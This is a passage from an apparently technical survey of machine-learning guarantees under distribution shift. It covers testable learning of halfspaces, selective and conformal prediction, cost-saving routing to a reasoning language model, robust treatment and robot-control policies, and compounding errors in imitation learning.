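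If no rule is perfect in both training and deployment, the error bound becomes a constant times λ, plus ε. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. For example, if every label flips in deployment but the inputs keep their distribution, the learner must still accept to satisfy completeness, and a rule that was nearly perfect in training will nearly always be wrong there.

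With unlimited computing time, a learner could meet both conditions by estimating the distance d used in the earlier bounds and accepting when the estimate is small. But all known algorithms for calculating d take exponential time, even for halfspaces, so the advance here is in speed.

### How moments certify a halfspace

Suppose the training inputs are standard Gaussian in n dimensions, and the correct label is +1 when v·x > τ and −1 otherwise. The learner is not given the unit vector v or the offset τ.

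If both labels are common enough in the training sample, the learner can estimate v and τ very precisely. For example, it can estimate the direction of v by averaging the inputs, each multiplied by its label. Only the labels of inputs close to the boundary then remain uncertain. The learner counts the deployment inputs on which two halfspaces within the estimation error could disagree, and rejects the deployment sample if there are too many.

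If almost every training label is −1, the boundary lies far out in a tail of the training distribution, and the learner can't find the boundary's direction. It can still output the rule "always −1", which is wrong only beyond the boundary. This rule would make many errors if a shift had moved many inputs there, so the learner checks the moments of the deployment inputs for such a shift.

A moment is the average of a product of coordinates, such as x₁²·x₂², which has degree 4. The learner compares every moment of the deployment sample, up to some degree, with its value for a Gaussian, and rejects if any of them is too far off. Expanding (v·x)⁴ gives a sum of products of degree 4. If those moments match, the average of (v·x)⁴ is close to its Gaussian value of 3, whatever v is. Markov's inequality then gives, approximately,

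share of deployment inputs with v·x > τ ≤ 3/τ⁴

For τ = 5, the rule "always −1" therefore errs on at most about 0.5% of the deployment sample, although the learner doesn't know v and the deployment distribution may otherwise look nothing like a Gaussian. In general, matching moments up to a degree proportional to ln(1/ε) is enough for an error of order ε. However, the number of moments to check grows quickly and is already 4.6 million for degrees up to 4 in 100 dimensions.

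Other classes need a more general argument, which uses a property called L₂ sandwiching. A class has this property if each rule in it lies everywhere between two polynomials of degree k whose average squared gap is small in training. The squared gap is itself a polynomial of degree at most 2k, so its average stays small in deployment if the moments up to degree 2k match those in training. A polynomial that fits the training labels well then stays close to the correct rule in deployment.

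### Running times and the distance to neural networks

The table gives some of the running times that Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove, where Õ hides logarithmic factors.

| Class | Training inputs | Must some rule be perfect? | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin | Log-concave, which includes Gaussian | No | Polynomial in n and 1/ε |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian | Yes | n^O(log 1/ε) |
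| All halfspaces | Gaussian or random bits | No | n^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Intersections of ℓ halfspaces | Gaussian or random bits | No | n^Õ(ℓ⁶/ε²) |
| Decision trees with s nodes | Random bits | No | n^O(log(s/ε)) |

These times rise steeply with accuracy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the third row has an exponent of 100 when ε is 10%.

For convex sets with Gaussian inputs and for monotone functions of n bits, when n is large enough, every TDS learner with ε and δ of at most 0.1 needs at least 2^(0.04n) training cases or at least that many deployment cases. At n = 1,000, that would be about 10¹² cases. Ordinary learning of these classes takes roughly 2^√n time at a fixed accuracy, so certifying a rule after a possible shift can be much harder than learning it.

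Other lower bounds apply to statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through averages, as gradient descent and moment matching do. For halfspaces with Gaussian inputs, these algorithms need about n^(log 1/ε) time even when some rule makes no errors, at least when n is no larger than a polynomial in 1/ε. The lower-bound proofs in *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (2024) use a deployment distribution that differs from a Gaussian only along one hidden direction, and even along that direction its low-degree moments match the Gaussian's.

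Stavropoulos objects that the usual guarantee for noisy labels is too weak. It bounds the error by λ plus the best training error plus ε, which equals three times the best error plus ε when there is no shift. If the best rule errs on 10% of cases, that bound is just over 30%. Requiring a small shift multiaccuracy error instead removes the best training error from the bound, which lowers it to just over 20% in the same example. However, statistical query algorithms for halfspaces then need time of at least n^Ω(1/ε).

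*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives the first provably efficient TDS algorithms for neural networks. Its fully polynomial-time algorithm covers networks with a single hidden layer of sigmoid units, and it requires that the training inputs be bounded and that polynomials of them not have heavy tails. Modern image and language networks have many layers, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs or text that could be used to check such conditions. The number of moments is also a problem. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so a distribution over such images has more than 11 billion moments of degree 2 alone.

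### Two results from May 2026

Abstaining on single cases, as a PQ learner does, seems more useful than rejecting a whole sample, as a TDS learner does. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that it is no harder, up to polynomial factors, when the training distribution can be anything. Earlier work had shown that a PQ learner can serve as a TDS learner, and they show how to turn a TDS learner into a PQ learner.

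If the TDS learner accepts, its rule can answer every case. If it rejects a deployment sample of size m, it has distinguished that sample from a training sample, which it would have accepted. Now replace the deployment inputs with training inputs one at a time. At some replacement, the chance of rejection must change by at least about 1/m. This yields a test that can tell a single deployment input from a single training input slightly better than chance. Klivans, Patel and colleagues combine many such weak tests to divide the inputs into regions, and treat each region according to what it contains:

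- Where the TDS learner accepts, they use the rule that it outputs for that region.
- Where almost all the inputs come from deployment, the new rule abstains.
- Where almost all the inputs come from training, any answer will do, because deployment cases rarely fall there.

The resulting rule abstains on at most a share ε of training cases and wrongly answers at most 2ε of deployment cases.

A fast PQ learner for halfspaces with arbitrary training distributions was already believed to be impossible, because it would solve long-standing open problems such as learning DNF formulas (ORs of ANDs). By this equivalence, the same holds for TDS learners, so the fast algorithms in the table need assumptions about the training inputs. Klivans, Patel and colleagues also showed that a learner can PQ-learn halfspaces in polynomial time, without assumptions about either distribution, if it can request the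 correct labels of inputs it chooses before it sees the deployment sample. Such labels would be easier to get from a simulator than from a hospital.

In *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026) still assume a known training distribution but make PQ learning faster. Goel and colleagues found the first efficient algorithms for this setting in 2024 using L₂ sandwiching, which requires two polynomials, one above and one below the target function, with a small average squared gap between them. The new method only needs the average gap to be small. For DNF formulas of size s on random bits, this cuts the running time from n^Õ(√s) to n^O(log² s) at a fixed accuracy. The gain is asymptotic, and at s = 10,000 the exponents are still close, at 100 and about 85 if constants and hidden logarithms are ignored.

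The method first learns a rule h from the training data, then removes suspicious deployment inputs. It requires only that certain averages over the remaining inputs be no more than some multiple R of their training values. It can't require the remaining inputs to have the same moments as the training data, because that may be impossible. Suppose training inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, deployment inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and h answers 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. The average answer is ½ in training and 1 in deployment, and no filter that keeps most training cases can make the two averages equal.

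To enforce this, it looks for a low-degree polynomial whose average over the inputs where h answers 1 is much larger in deployment than in training. It then abstains on any of these inputs where the polynomial exceeds a threshold, chosen so that the rejected region contains far more deployment cases than training cases. It does the same where h answers 0, and repeats both steps until it finds no more such polynomials. The name comes from Chow parameters, which are averages of a rule's output multiplied by products of coordinates.

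With a rejection rate of at most η, the method guarantees

selective error ≤ λ_D + (λ_T + best training error)/η + ε

where λ_T and λ_D are the training and deployment parts of the joint error. Suppose the best rule errs on 1% of cases in both places. If the learner can reject 10% of training cases, the limit is 1% + 2%/0.1 = 21%, plus ε. Chandrasekaran and colleagues call this the sharpest known dependence on these errors, but even a little noise makes the certificate weak unless the rule abstains often.

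### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, is a compromise between answering and abstaining. It outputs a set of possible answers that contains the truth with a stated probability, called the coverage. For a yes-or-no question, a set with both answers amounts to an abstention.

The simplest version starts with any trained model and a score that measures how badly a label y fits an input x. It calculates this score for m labelled calibration cases that the model has not seen, and sets q to the kth smallest score, where k is (m + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The set for a new input contains every label with a score of at most q. With m = 999 and α = 0.05, q is the 950th smallest score.

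The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any of the m + 1 ranks (ignoring ties), so with m = 999 it is among the lowest 950 with probability 95%. The guarantee averages over all cases, so it can hold overall while failing badly for one group.

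In the two-group example, the rule's single answers are right for 95.2% of training cases, so sets with one label each already have 95% coverage. In deployment, their coverage falls to 81.2%. If the sets for group A stay the same, then to restore 95% coverage, the sets for group B can miss the true label for at most 7% of patients, instead of 30%. Many patients in B would therefore have to receive both labels.

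Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Ramdas (2019) showed how to do this in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. Their method weights each calibration score by its density ratio, assigns the new case's weight to an infinitely bad score, and takes the weighted 95% point of all these scores as q. Coverage is again at least 95%, provided that covariate shift holds and the ratios are known exactly. But a small calibration sample can make the sets useless. With 90 calibration cases from A and 10 from B, the weights add up to 100. A new patient from B adds a weight of 6, which is 5.7% of the new total. Because this exceeds 5%, q is infinite and the set contains both labels whatever the model predicts.

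If nobody knows the ratios, the total variation bound from the first section still limits the fall in coverage, here to 50 points, which leaves a guarantee of only 45%. Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more flexible bound for weights fixed in advance. If the cases are independent,

coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 × (sum over calibration cases of weight share × distance)

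where the distance is the total variation distance between the distributions of that case and the new one. This is useful when conditions drift slowly. Suppose each step back in time adds 0.0001 to the distance. With equal weights on the last 1,000 cases, coverage can fall by up to 10 points. If each case instead counts 1% less than the next more recent one, the loss is at most 2 points, although q then depends on fewer effective cases.

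### A limit on what a cheaper model loses

*PAC Reasoning* (2025) applies a similar calibration step to language models. A model that writes out long chains of reasoning is accurate but uses a lot of compute, so a model that skips this reasoning answers first. If the non-reasoning model's uncertainty score reaches a threshold, the reasoning model answers instead. One such score is 1 minus the average probability that the non-reasoning model gave to the words and word fragments in its answer.

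The user picks a tolerance, such as a 3% loss. The method tests a list of thresholds in increasing order, calculating a 95% upper confidence bound on the loss for each. It stops at the first bound above the tolerance and uses the threshold before it. Raising the threshold can never reduce the true loss, so the method can pick an unsafe threshold, meaning one whose true loss exceeds the tolerance, only if the lowest unsafe threshold passes its test. That has at most a 5% chance of happening, so the method doesn't need the union bound used in the finite-class proof. The theorem is that the expected loss stays within the tolerance with probability at least 95%, if the calibration problems are independent draws from the deployment distribution.

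In one experiment, the calibration set was 300 problems from MATH-500, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The test sets had 200 problems each, including some from AIME, a harder competition. The theorem doesn't cover this shift. The table gives averages over 100 repetitions with a tolerance of 3%.

| AIME problems among the 200 | Loss | Problems sent to the reasoning model | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
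| 20 | 1.9% | 27% | 19.0% |
| 40 | 2.2% | 33% | 6.6% |
| 60 | 2.1% | 37% | 0.5% |

With 60 AIME problems, the calibration guarantee and the mix alone would only limit the loss to 0.7 × 3% + 30% = 32.1%. The actual loss was much lower because the cheap model was less certain on harder problems, so the reasoning model answered more of them. The main effect of the shift was therefore to reduce token savings. On AIME problems alone, with a tolerance of 2%, the reasoning model answered 98% of the problems and the system used 33% more tokens than the reasoning model would have used by itself.

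This safeguard works only if unfamiliar problems raise the uncertainty score. The detector of AI-written text described earlier was at least 95% confident in most of its mistakes on unfamiliar human writing, and a cheap model with that flaw would keep the cases it gets wrong. The averages also don't show how often single runs exceeded the tolerance. With another score, based on the cheap model's stated confidence, the average loss reached 2.9%, so single runs could often have exceeded 3%.

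Even without a shift, the guarantee can hold less than 95% of the time. The main experiments use a normal approximation for the confidence bound. In a simulation with rare losses and 500 calibration cases, the true loss exceeded the tolerance in 11.7% of runs with this approximation and 4.3% with an exact binomial bound. The guarantee also doesn't limit how far accuracy can fall, because the loss counts only problems that the reasoning model gets right and the combined system gets wrong. If both models get harder problems wrong, the loss on those problems is zero.

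## Policies carried to new populations and environments

Most of the rules so far make predictions, which are easy to score when the correct label is known. Actions are harder to score because the data usually show only the outcome of the action taken. Economists have derived guarantees for this setting by studying treatment rules, which are policies that decide whom to treat.

### Learning whom to treat

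Every patient has two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without it, and a trial reveals only one of them. If a rule would treat a patient who went untreated in the trial, that patient's outcome under the rule is unknown. The learner therefore can't count a rule's mistakes on the training sample.

Randomisation gets round this. To estimate a rule's value, meaning the average outcome if everyone followed it, the learner keeps only the patients whose actual treatment a matches the rule's choice π(x), and divides each outcome y by the probability of that treatment:

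estimated value of π = average over all patients of 1[a = π(x)] · y / Pr(a | x)

In a trial that assigned treatments by a fair coin toss, about half the patients received the treatment a given rule would choose, and each of them counts double in the estimate of the rule's average outcome. This estimate is correct on average for a rule chosen in advance, so the proof for finite classes still applies with one change. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and every patient had a probability of at least κ of receiving each treatment, the terms in the average range from 0 to 1/κ instead of 0 to 1, which makes the margin of error 1/κ times as wide. With 1,000 rules, 10,000 patients and 95% confidence, the margin is 4.6 percentage points for a fair coin (κ = 0.5) and 23 points for κ = 0.1.

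The learner picks the rule with the highest estimated value. That rule's regret, here the shortfall from the best rule in the class, is at most twice the margin, because the estimates may overestimate the chosen rule's value by up to one margin and underestimate the best rule's value by up to another.

Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018), in *Who Should Be Treated?*, extended this to infinite classes. For a class of VC dimension v and a sample of m people, they proved that

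expected regret ≤ C · (M/κ) · √(v/m)

where M is the range of the outcomes and C is a universal constant. The theorem assumes that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, treatment did not depend on the potential outcomes. Kitagawa and Tetenov also showed that no method can improve on the dependence on v and m for every population that meets their conditions.

Some methods for learning treatment rules need to know the treatment probabilities, which hospital records rarely supply. Athey and Wager (2021), in *Policy Learning with Observational Data*, estimate these probabilities and also predict each patient's outcome under each treatment. They score a rule by the predicted outcomes plus a weighted correction for the prediction errors. The errors of the two estimates multiply, so both can shrink fairly slowly, for instance like m^(−1/4), and still leave a regret of order √(v/m),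 where m is the number of patients and v is the VC dimension of the class of rules. Their theorem requires that the records contain either everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, or a source of variation in treatment that is as good as random.

Both theorems measure regret in the population that supplied the data.

### A different population of patients

Suppose 60% of untreated patients recover in each group of the two-group example. Treatment raises this to 70% in group A and lowers it to 50% in group B. The table gives the recovery rates under three rules.

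| Rule | Trial population (90% A, 10% B) | Deployment population (40% A, 60% B) |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 68% | 58% |
| Treat nobody | 60% | 60% |
| Treat only group A | 69% | 64% |

If the records don't show which group each person belongs to, the learner has to choose between the first two rules. It chooses to treat everyone, which has no regret in the trial population but a regret of 2 points in deployment. A larger trial with the same mix of groups would only make this choice more certain.

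If the records do show the group, treating only group A is best in both populations and in any other mix. More generally, if a class contains the rule that gives each kind of patient the better treatment, that rule is best in any mix, as long as the effects stay the same. But people often choose a simple class, to keep v small or to have a rule that doctors can follow, and a simple class may well not contain the rule that gives each kind of patient the better treatment.

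Adjaho and Christensen (2022), in *Externally Valid Policy Choice*, separate changes in outcomes from changes in characteristics. Suppose the distribution of patients' characteristics stays the same, but their potential outcomes may change by up to ε on average. The worst case for any rule is that the whole change lowers the outcomes that the rule produces. If those outcomes can fall that far, every rule loses exactly ε, so the rule that was best in the trial also has the best worst case. When characteristics can change too, rules lose different amounts. A patient near a rule's boundary may cross it, which lowers outcomes most where treatment has a large effect. Adjaho and Christensen develop methods that account for this, given a limit on the size of the changes.

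In *Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead allow any deployment distribution whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the training distribution is at most r. In a batch bandit problem, the learner has a fixed record of cases, actions and their outcomes. They pick the rule with the highest worst-case value over the allowed distributions. Assuming that treatment probabilities are known and stay away from zero, they prove that the regret in worst-case value shrinks like 1/√m, where m is the number of recorded cases. The guarantee doesn't cover deployment populations with kinds of patients that were impossible in the trial, since the divergence would then be infinite.

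For a yes-or-no outcome with success rate p, the worst case is the smallest q that satisfies

q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ r

The 40–60 mix has a divergence of 0.751 from the 90–10 mix. At r = 0.751, the worst-case recovery rate is 9.6% if the hospital treats everyone and 3.5% if it treats nobody. The robust learner therefore treats everyone, like the ordinary learner, although treating nobody is better in the actual deployment population. As with the cap on the density ratio, the robust ranking can differ from the ordinary one only when outcomes are graded, as earnings are.

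### Whole environments as training cases

Each action a robot takes affects what it observes next, so the steps of a single run are not independent cases. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, avoid this problem by treating a whole environment as one case. An environment can be a field of obstacles, a gust of wind or an object to grasp. Running a policy in it from start to finish yields one cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. If the environments are drawn independently from one distribution, the costs of a fixed policy in them are also independent.

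This reduces the problem to ordinary learning, with the environment as the input, the resulting trajectory as the prediction and the cost as the loss. The PAC-Bayes formula from the first section applies, with N training environments in place of m training cases. It bounds the average cost of policies drawn at random from Q in new environments.

The reduction requires the robot's designers to be able to calculate the cost of any policy in any training environment. A simulator lets them do this. It also removes the difficulty with treatment rules, because the designers can run every candidate policy in the same room. They don't need a formula for the distribution of rooms, and the dynamics can be as complicated as the simulator allows.

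Majumdar and colleagues train policies by minimising the bound. For a finite set of policies, they solve a series of convex problems. For neural networks, they use gradient descent on a smooth substitute for the cost, then calculate the final bound with the true cost.

The first test simulated a ground vehicle steering among 20 to 40 cylinders using 20 distance readings. Q was a distribution over 50 steering policies. Each guarantee holds with 99% confidence.

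| Training environments | Guaranteed success rate | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| 500 | 86.5% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |

These guarantees are much closer to the measured rates than most of the bounds for image networks, partly because 50 policies is a very small class. When the vehicle could use any steering policy with ten adjustable parameters, the measured success rate with 100 environments was higher, at 92.5%, but the guarantee was lower, at 77.6%.

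A robot arm controlled by a neural network had a guaranteed success rate of at least 70.6% after training on 2,000 objects, and it grasped 82.0% of 1,000 new objects in simulation. The same network trained without the bound's divergence term grasped 78.0%, so minimising the bound also seems to have reduced overfitting.

The physical test used a small drone. Training in 1,000 simulated environments gave a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%, and the drone then succeeded in 18 of 20 real flights. This result is encouraging, but it is compatible with any success rate from about 68% to 99%. The guarantee also doesn't strictly cover the real flights, because the training environments were simulated. Majumdar and colleagues reduced the difference between simulation and reality by fitting the simulator to the drone's measured behaviour and by calculating the drone's distance readings from a motion-tracking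 system.

Later work changed where P comes from. Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2021), in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, build P from expert demonstrations, then adjust it in new training environments to improve the bound. Hsu, Ren and colleagues, in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, obtain P by training in varied simulations ("Sim") and Q by further training in more realistic settings ("Lab"). Since a PAC-Bayes bound holds for any P fixed beforehand, the guarantee holds however the Sim environments differ from the real ones. It does assume that the Lab environments come from the same distribution as the real ones. Hsu and colleagues say that a reasonably tight bound requires at least a few hundred Lab environments, and they used simulated ones for the Lab stage too.

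### New rooms from a new source

PAC-Bayes control covers rooms that the robot has never seen, but only if they come from the same distribution as the training rooms. The theorem assumes that rooms are drawn independently from that distribution, so it allows for variety among rooms but not for a change in how often each kind of room occurs. Suppose that in the two-group example, group A is open rooms, group B is cluttered rooms, and an error is a drone crash. The drone then crashes in 4.8% of new rooms from the training source, but in 18.8% of the rooms in a building with the deployment mix.

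Majumdar and colleagues therefore add a robust version that covers all distributions within a chosen Kullback–Leibler divergence of the training distribution, the same set that Si and colleagues use. They first bound the training cost as before, then find the highest deployment cost under any distribution in that set. In the drone example, with a divergence of 0.751 and a known training crash rate of 4.8%, this limits the deployment crash rate to 46.6%, compared with 28.8% from the cap on the density ratio for the same shift.

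The test on the ground vehicle used a much smaller shift, with a divergence of 0.082, in which the obstacles tended to be larger than in training. The results are for 5,000 training environments.

| Obstacles in training | Environments the bound covers | Highest collision rate under the bound | Measured collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | The same kind | 7.0% | 5.4% |
| Smaller | Any within the divergence | 19.7% | 8.2% with larger obstacles |
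| Larger | The same kind | 11.0% | 7.9% |

The measured rate of 8.2% exceeded the ordinary bound of 7.0%, so even this mild shift broke a guarantee that did not account for shift. The robust bound held but was more than twice the measured rate. Training on the larger obstacles lowered the bound to 11.0% but hardly improved the driving, so the new environments mainly provided evidence about how well the vehicle would perform.

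As in Si and colleagues' method, robust training makes the same choice as ordinary training when every cost is 0 or 1.

### Treating a broken bound as an alarm

If a valid bound fails in deployment, the distribution has probably changed. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) base a test on this in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*. They count only shifts that raise the policy's expected cost, and they assume nothing about a shift's size or form.

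They first need a bound for one particular policy, since the robot runs only one in each new environment. They use a version of PAC-Bayes that holds for a single random draw from Q, at the price of a different divergence and a larger confidence term. The robot then runs in n new environments, and the detector raises an alarm if

average new cost − √( ln(1/δ′) / (2n) ) > upper bound on the training cost

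The left side is a lower bound on the deployment cost, obtained from Hoeffding's inequality. If the upper bound fails with probability at most δ, the probability of a false alarm is at most δ + δ′. A second test uses a lower bound on the training cost and classifies the new environments as safe if the policy does clearly better in them than in training. If neither test gives a result, the detector returns "unknown".

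A robot arm trained to grasp mugs had an upper bound of 10% on its failure rate. When Farid and colleagues gave it bowls instead, the detector raised the alarm after four attempts in simulation and three on a real arm. Small shifts take much longer to detect. For the drone with a bound of 7.1% and a deployment crash rate of 18.8%, the alarm with δ′ = 0.05 would take about 110 flights, including about 21 crashes. If the crash rate rose only from 4.8% to 7%, the alarm would probably never sound, because the rate would still be below the bound.

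Because the new test uses costs, it is less likely to flag harmless shifts than two standard detectors, which use the confidence of the network's outputs. In one simulated setting, the obstacles were arranged differently but the drone did about as well as in training. The standard detectors flagged 100% and 98.6% of the test sets, while the new test flagged 0.1%. The new test also detected strong wind from a fan after ten real flights, although wind doesn't appear in the depth images that the policy receives. In ten flights with narrower gaps between obstacles, however, the evidence fell short of the 95% threshold. The standard detectors were quicker to flag small shifts that did affect performance.

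Farid and colleagues also describe the false-negative rate as limited, but this limit covers only cases where the detector wrongly declares the environment safe. The detector can still answer "unknown" indefinitely after a harmful shift. Because it works from costs, the robot also has to fail before the detector gives a warning. They suggest predicting the costs instead, which would bring back the question of whether the predictions hold after a shift.

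### New trajectories in the same environment

Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, look inside the episode instead of reducing it to a single number. Their bound is for reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from rewards by trial and error. It depends on the mixing time τ, roughly the number of steps after which the starting state no longer affects where the system is likely to be. For T episodes of H steps, rewards between 0 and R, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count less, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

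average value under Q ≥ estimated value − R·√( τ·(1 − γ^(2H))·( KL(Q‖P) + ln(√2/δ) ) / ( T·(1 − γ²) ) )

With 1,000 long episodes, γ = 0.99, R = 1, a divergence of 10 and δ = 0.05, the highest possible value is about 100. The subtracted term is 0.8 if τ is 1, 8.2 if τ is 100, and 26 if τ is 1,000. The ordinary PAC-Bayes formula, with each episode as one case, gives 9.3 for any τ, so in this example the new bound is better only if the influence of the system's past fades within about 130 steps.

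The mixing time is also unknown in practice. Zitouni and colleagues estimate it from how quickly the correlation between successive rewards fades, and they warn that an estimate that is too low makes the certificate tighter than is justified. On four simulated walking and running robots, their algorithm earned about as much reward as the standard method it builds on, and the guaranteed value moved closer to the measured value during training.

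The data can come from a different policy than the one being evaluated, because the method corrects for the difference by weighting whole episodes. But the theorem holds only if the environment stays the same, so the certificate would no longer apply if, for example, the floor became more slippery after training.

### A penalty that depends on the controller

Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, object that in the earlier robust bound the allowance for the shift does not depend on the policy, so training can't reduce it. They measure the shift by transport distance instead, with the plain distance moved as the cost, and allow any distribution of disturbances within ρ of the training distribution. If a unit change in the disturbance can change the loss of controller K by at most L(K), then

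worst expected loss of K ≤ expected training loss of K + ρ·L(K)

A PAC-Bayes bound for losses with no upper limit then replaces the expected training loss, averaged over Q, with its average on the sample plus a margin.

For a known linear system, L(K) is easy to bound. A matrix determined by the controller and the system maps a sequence of disturbances to a sequence of states and control inputs, and the loss is the weighted size of the result. The largest factor by which the matrix can magnify a disturbance serves as L(K). A controller that magnifies disturbances less has a smaller penalty, so robust training can lead to a different controller than training without the penalty.

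Herceg and Antunes tested this in one simulation of a system with two state variables over ten steps. The training disturbances were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 22 coordinates, so a typical disturbance was about 0.09 in length. They set the radius ρ to 0.08 and shifted the mean of the disturbances by no more than that. The ordinary PAC-Bayes bound was below the actual loss at every sample size they tried, while the robust bound held. The robust controller also had a lower loss on the shifted disturbances.

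The allowed shift was almost as large as a typical disturbance, so the bound covers more than tiny changes. But Herceg and Antunes chose the shift to fit the radius. The explicit formulas also require a linear system with known dynamics, so they don't apply to the obstacle-avoiding drone or the grasping arm.

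## Policies whose actions change the data they meet

The robust bounds for robots cover shifts that come from the environment, such as larger obstacles or a different pattern of disturbances. A policy can also cause a shift itself, because its actions help determine which cases come next.

### Compounding errors in imitation

In imitation learning, a policy learns from recordings of an expert, such as a human driver. The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which treats each recorded situation (a state) as an input and the expert's action as its label. The recordings mostly contain states that a good driver gets into. If the learned policy drifts towards the kerb, it may reach states that the recordings don't include, where it has no examples of how to steer back.

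Let a run have T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the learner's average chance per step of choosing a different action than the expert, measured in the states that the expert reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate an earlier theorem by Ross and Bagnell that the learner's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The argument has two steps:

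1. Until its first mistake, the learner takes the expert's actions and so meets the expert's states. By the union bound, the chance of a mistake somewhere in the run is at most Tε.
2. After a mistake, the learner may be in unfamiliar states for the rest of the run, which can cost up to T.

With ε = 1% and T = 100, the bound is 100, the highest possible cost, so it is vacuous. The actual cost can also be large. If the learner has a 1% chance of a first mistake at each step, and every step from then on has a cost of 1, the expected total cost is 37, while multiplying the error rate by the number of steps gives only 1.

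Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), collects training data in the states that the learner reaches:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Run that policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states, and add the answers to the training data.
4. Train a new policy on all the data so far, and go back to step 2.

To see why this helps, suppose the error rate ε is now measured in the learner's own states, and one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A policy that follows the learner for t steps and then the expert differs in a single action from one that follows the learner for t + 1 steps and then the expert. That action is wrong with an average probability of ε, so each such change adds at most uε to the expected cost on average. Replacing the expert with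 the learner for the whole run takes T changes, so the extra cost is at most uTε. If the expert can limit the added cost of any mistake to 5, the bound for ε = 1% and T = 100 is 5, whereas T²ε is 100. But if one wrong action can ruin the whole run, u is about T and the bound is T²ε again.

DAgger's guarantee has a similar form. If the training loss is strongly convex, then after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of its policies has an extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the lowest average loss that any single policy in the class achieves on the states from all rounds. ε may be higher than the error rate on the expert's recordings, because the policy must also imitate the expert's recoveries. The expert has to stay available throughout, which can be expensive or impossible.

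### How many demonstrations cloning needs

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that behaviour cloning often doesn't need far more data for long tasks than methods like DAgger. Many researchers had concluded otherwise from the T²ε bound.

Suppose a learner chooses among N deterministic policies, one of which is the expert's, and picks one that matches every action in n recorded runs of the expert. A policy that would depart from the expert in a share p of runs matches all n recordings with probability (1 − p)^n. By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, no policy that matches the recordings departs from the expert in more than a share ln(N/δ)/n of runs. For 1,000 policies, 10,000 runs and δ = 0.05, that share is 0.1%. The learner's policy and the expert's act identically until the first departure, so a departure is equally likely whichever of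 them is in control. The learner's expected total reward is therefore below the expert's by at most 0.1% of the range of possible totals, however many steps a run has.

The older analysis first bounds the average error per step by about ln(N/δ)/n, then multiplies by T to bound the chance of any mistake in a run. The first bound can be tight when mistakes are concentrated in a few runs, whereas multiplying by T can be tight when they are spread thinly over many. The newer analysis changes the estimate of how many recordings it takes to make mistakes rare. The theorem of Ross and Bagnell still holds, and a policy known only to have ε = 1% can still fail badly.

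Foster and colleagues prove a more general version for learners that minimise the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. Language models train on the same loss. If the total reward in a run is between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1 − δ

regret relative to the expert ≤ 8R · ln(2N/δ) / n

With the numbers above and R = 100, that is 0.85. Foster and colleagues also prove that, when each step has its own reward, no method can improve on this dependence on run length and number of runs without further assumptions about the class, even if the method can query the expert as DAgger does. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, regret did not grow with run length once they had scaled the rewards to be comparable.

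The result has three main conditions:

- **The class contains the expert's policy.** Rohatgi and Block (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show what happens otherwise. The learner's error can then exceed that of the best policy in the class by a factor that grows with the length of the sequence. They prove that any objective of the next-token kind has this problem, although other methods can avoid it if computing time is no concern.
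- **The policy uses the same parameters at every step.** If it has separate parameters for each step, ln N grows in proportion to T and the quadratic dependence returns. DAgger can then do better.
- **The expert is deterministic.** If the expert sometimes acts at random, regret shrinks like 1/√n in general, and the number of runs needed can again grow like T².

The argument also relies on the learner matching the expert exactly. A learner can do this when choosing a word or pressing a button, but its steering angle will nearly always be slightly off, so it departs from the expert at the first step. If the deviation then grew by 10% at each step, it would be almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that such exponential growth can occur even when the controlled system is stable, because the imperfect policy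 and the system feed back into each other. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) therefore describes the guarantee of Foster and colleagues as ill-suited to continuous control. Broader expert demonstrations can help, since good coverage avoids the problem even in unstable systems.

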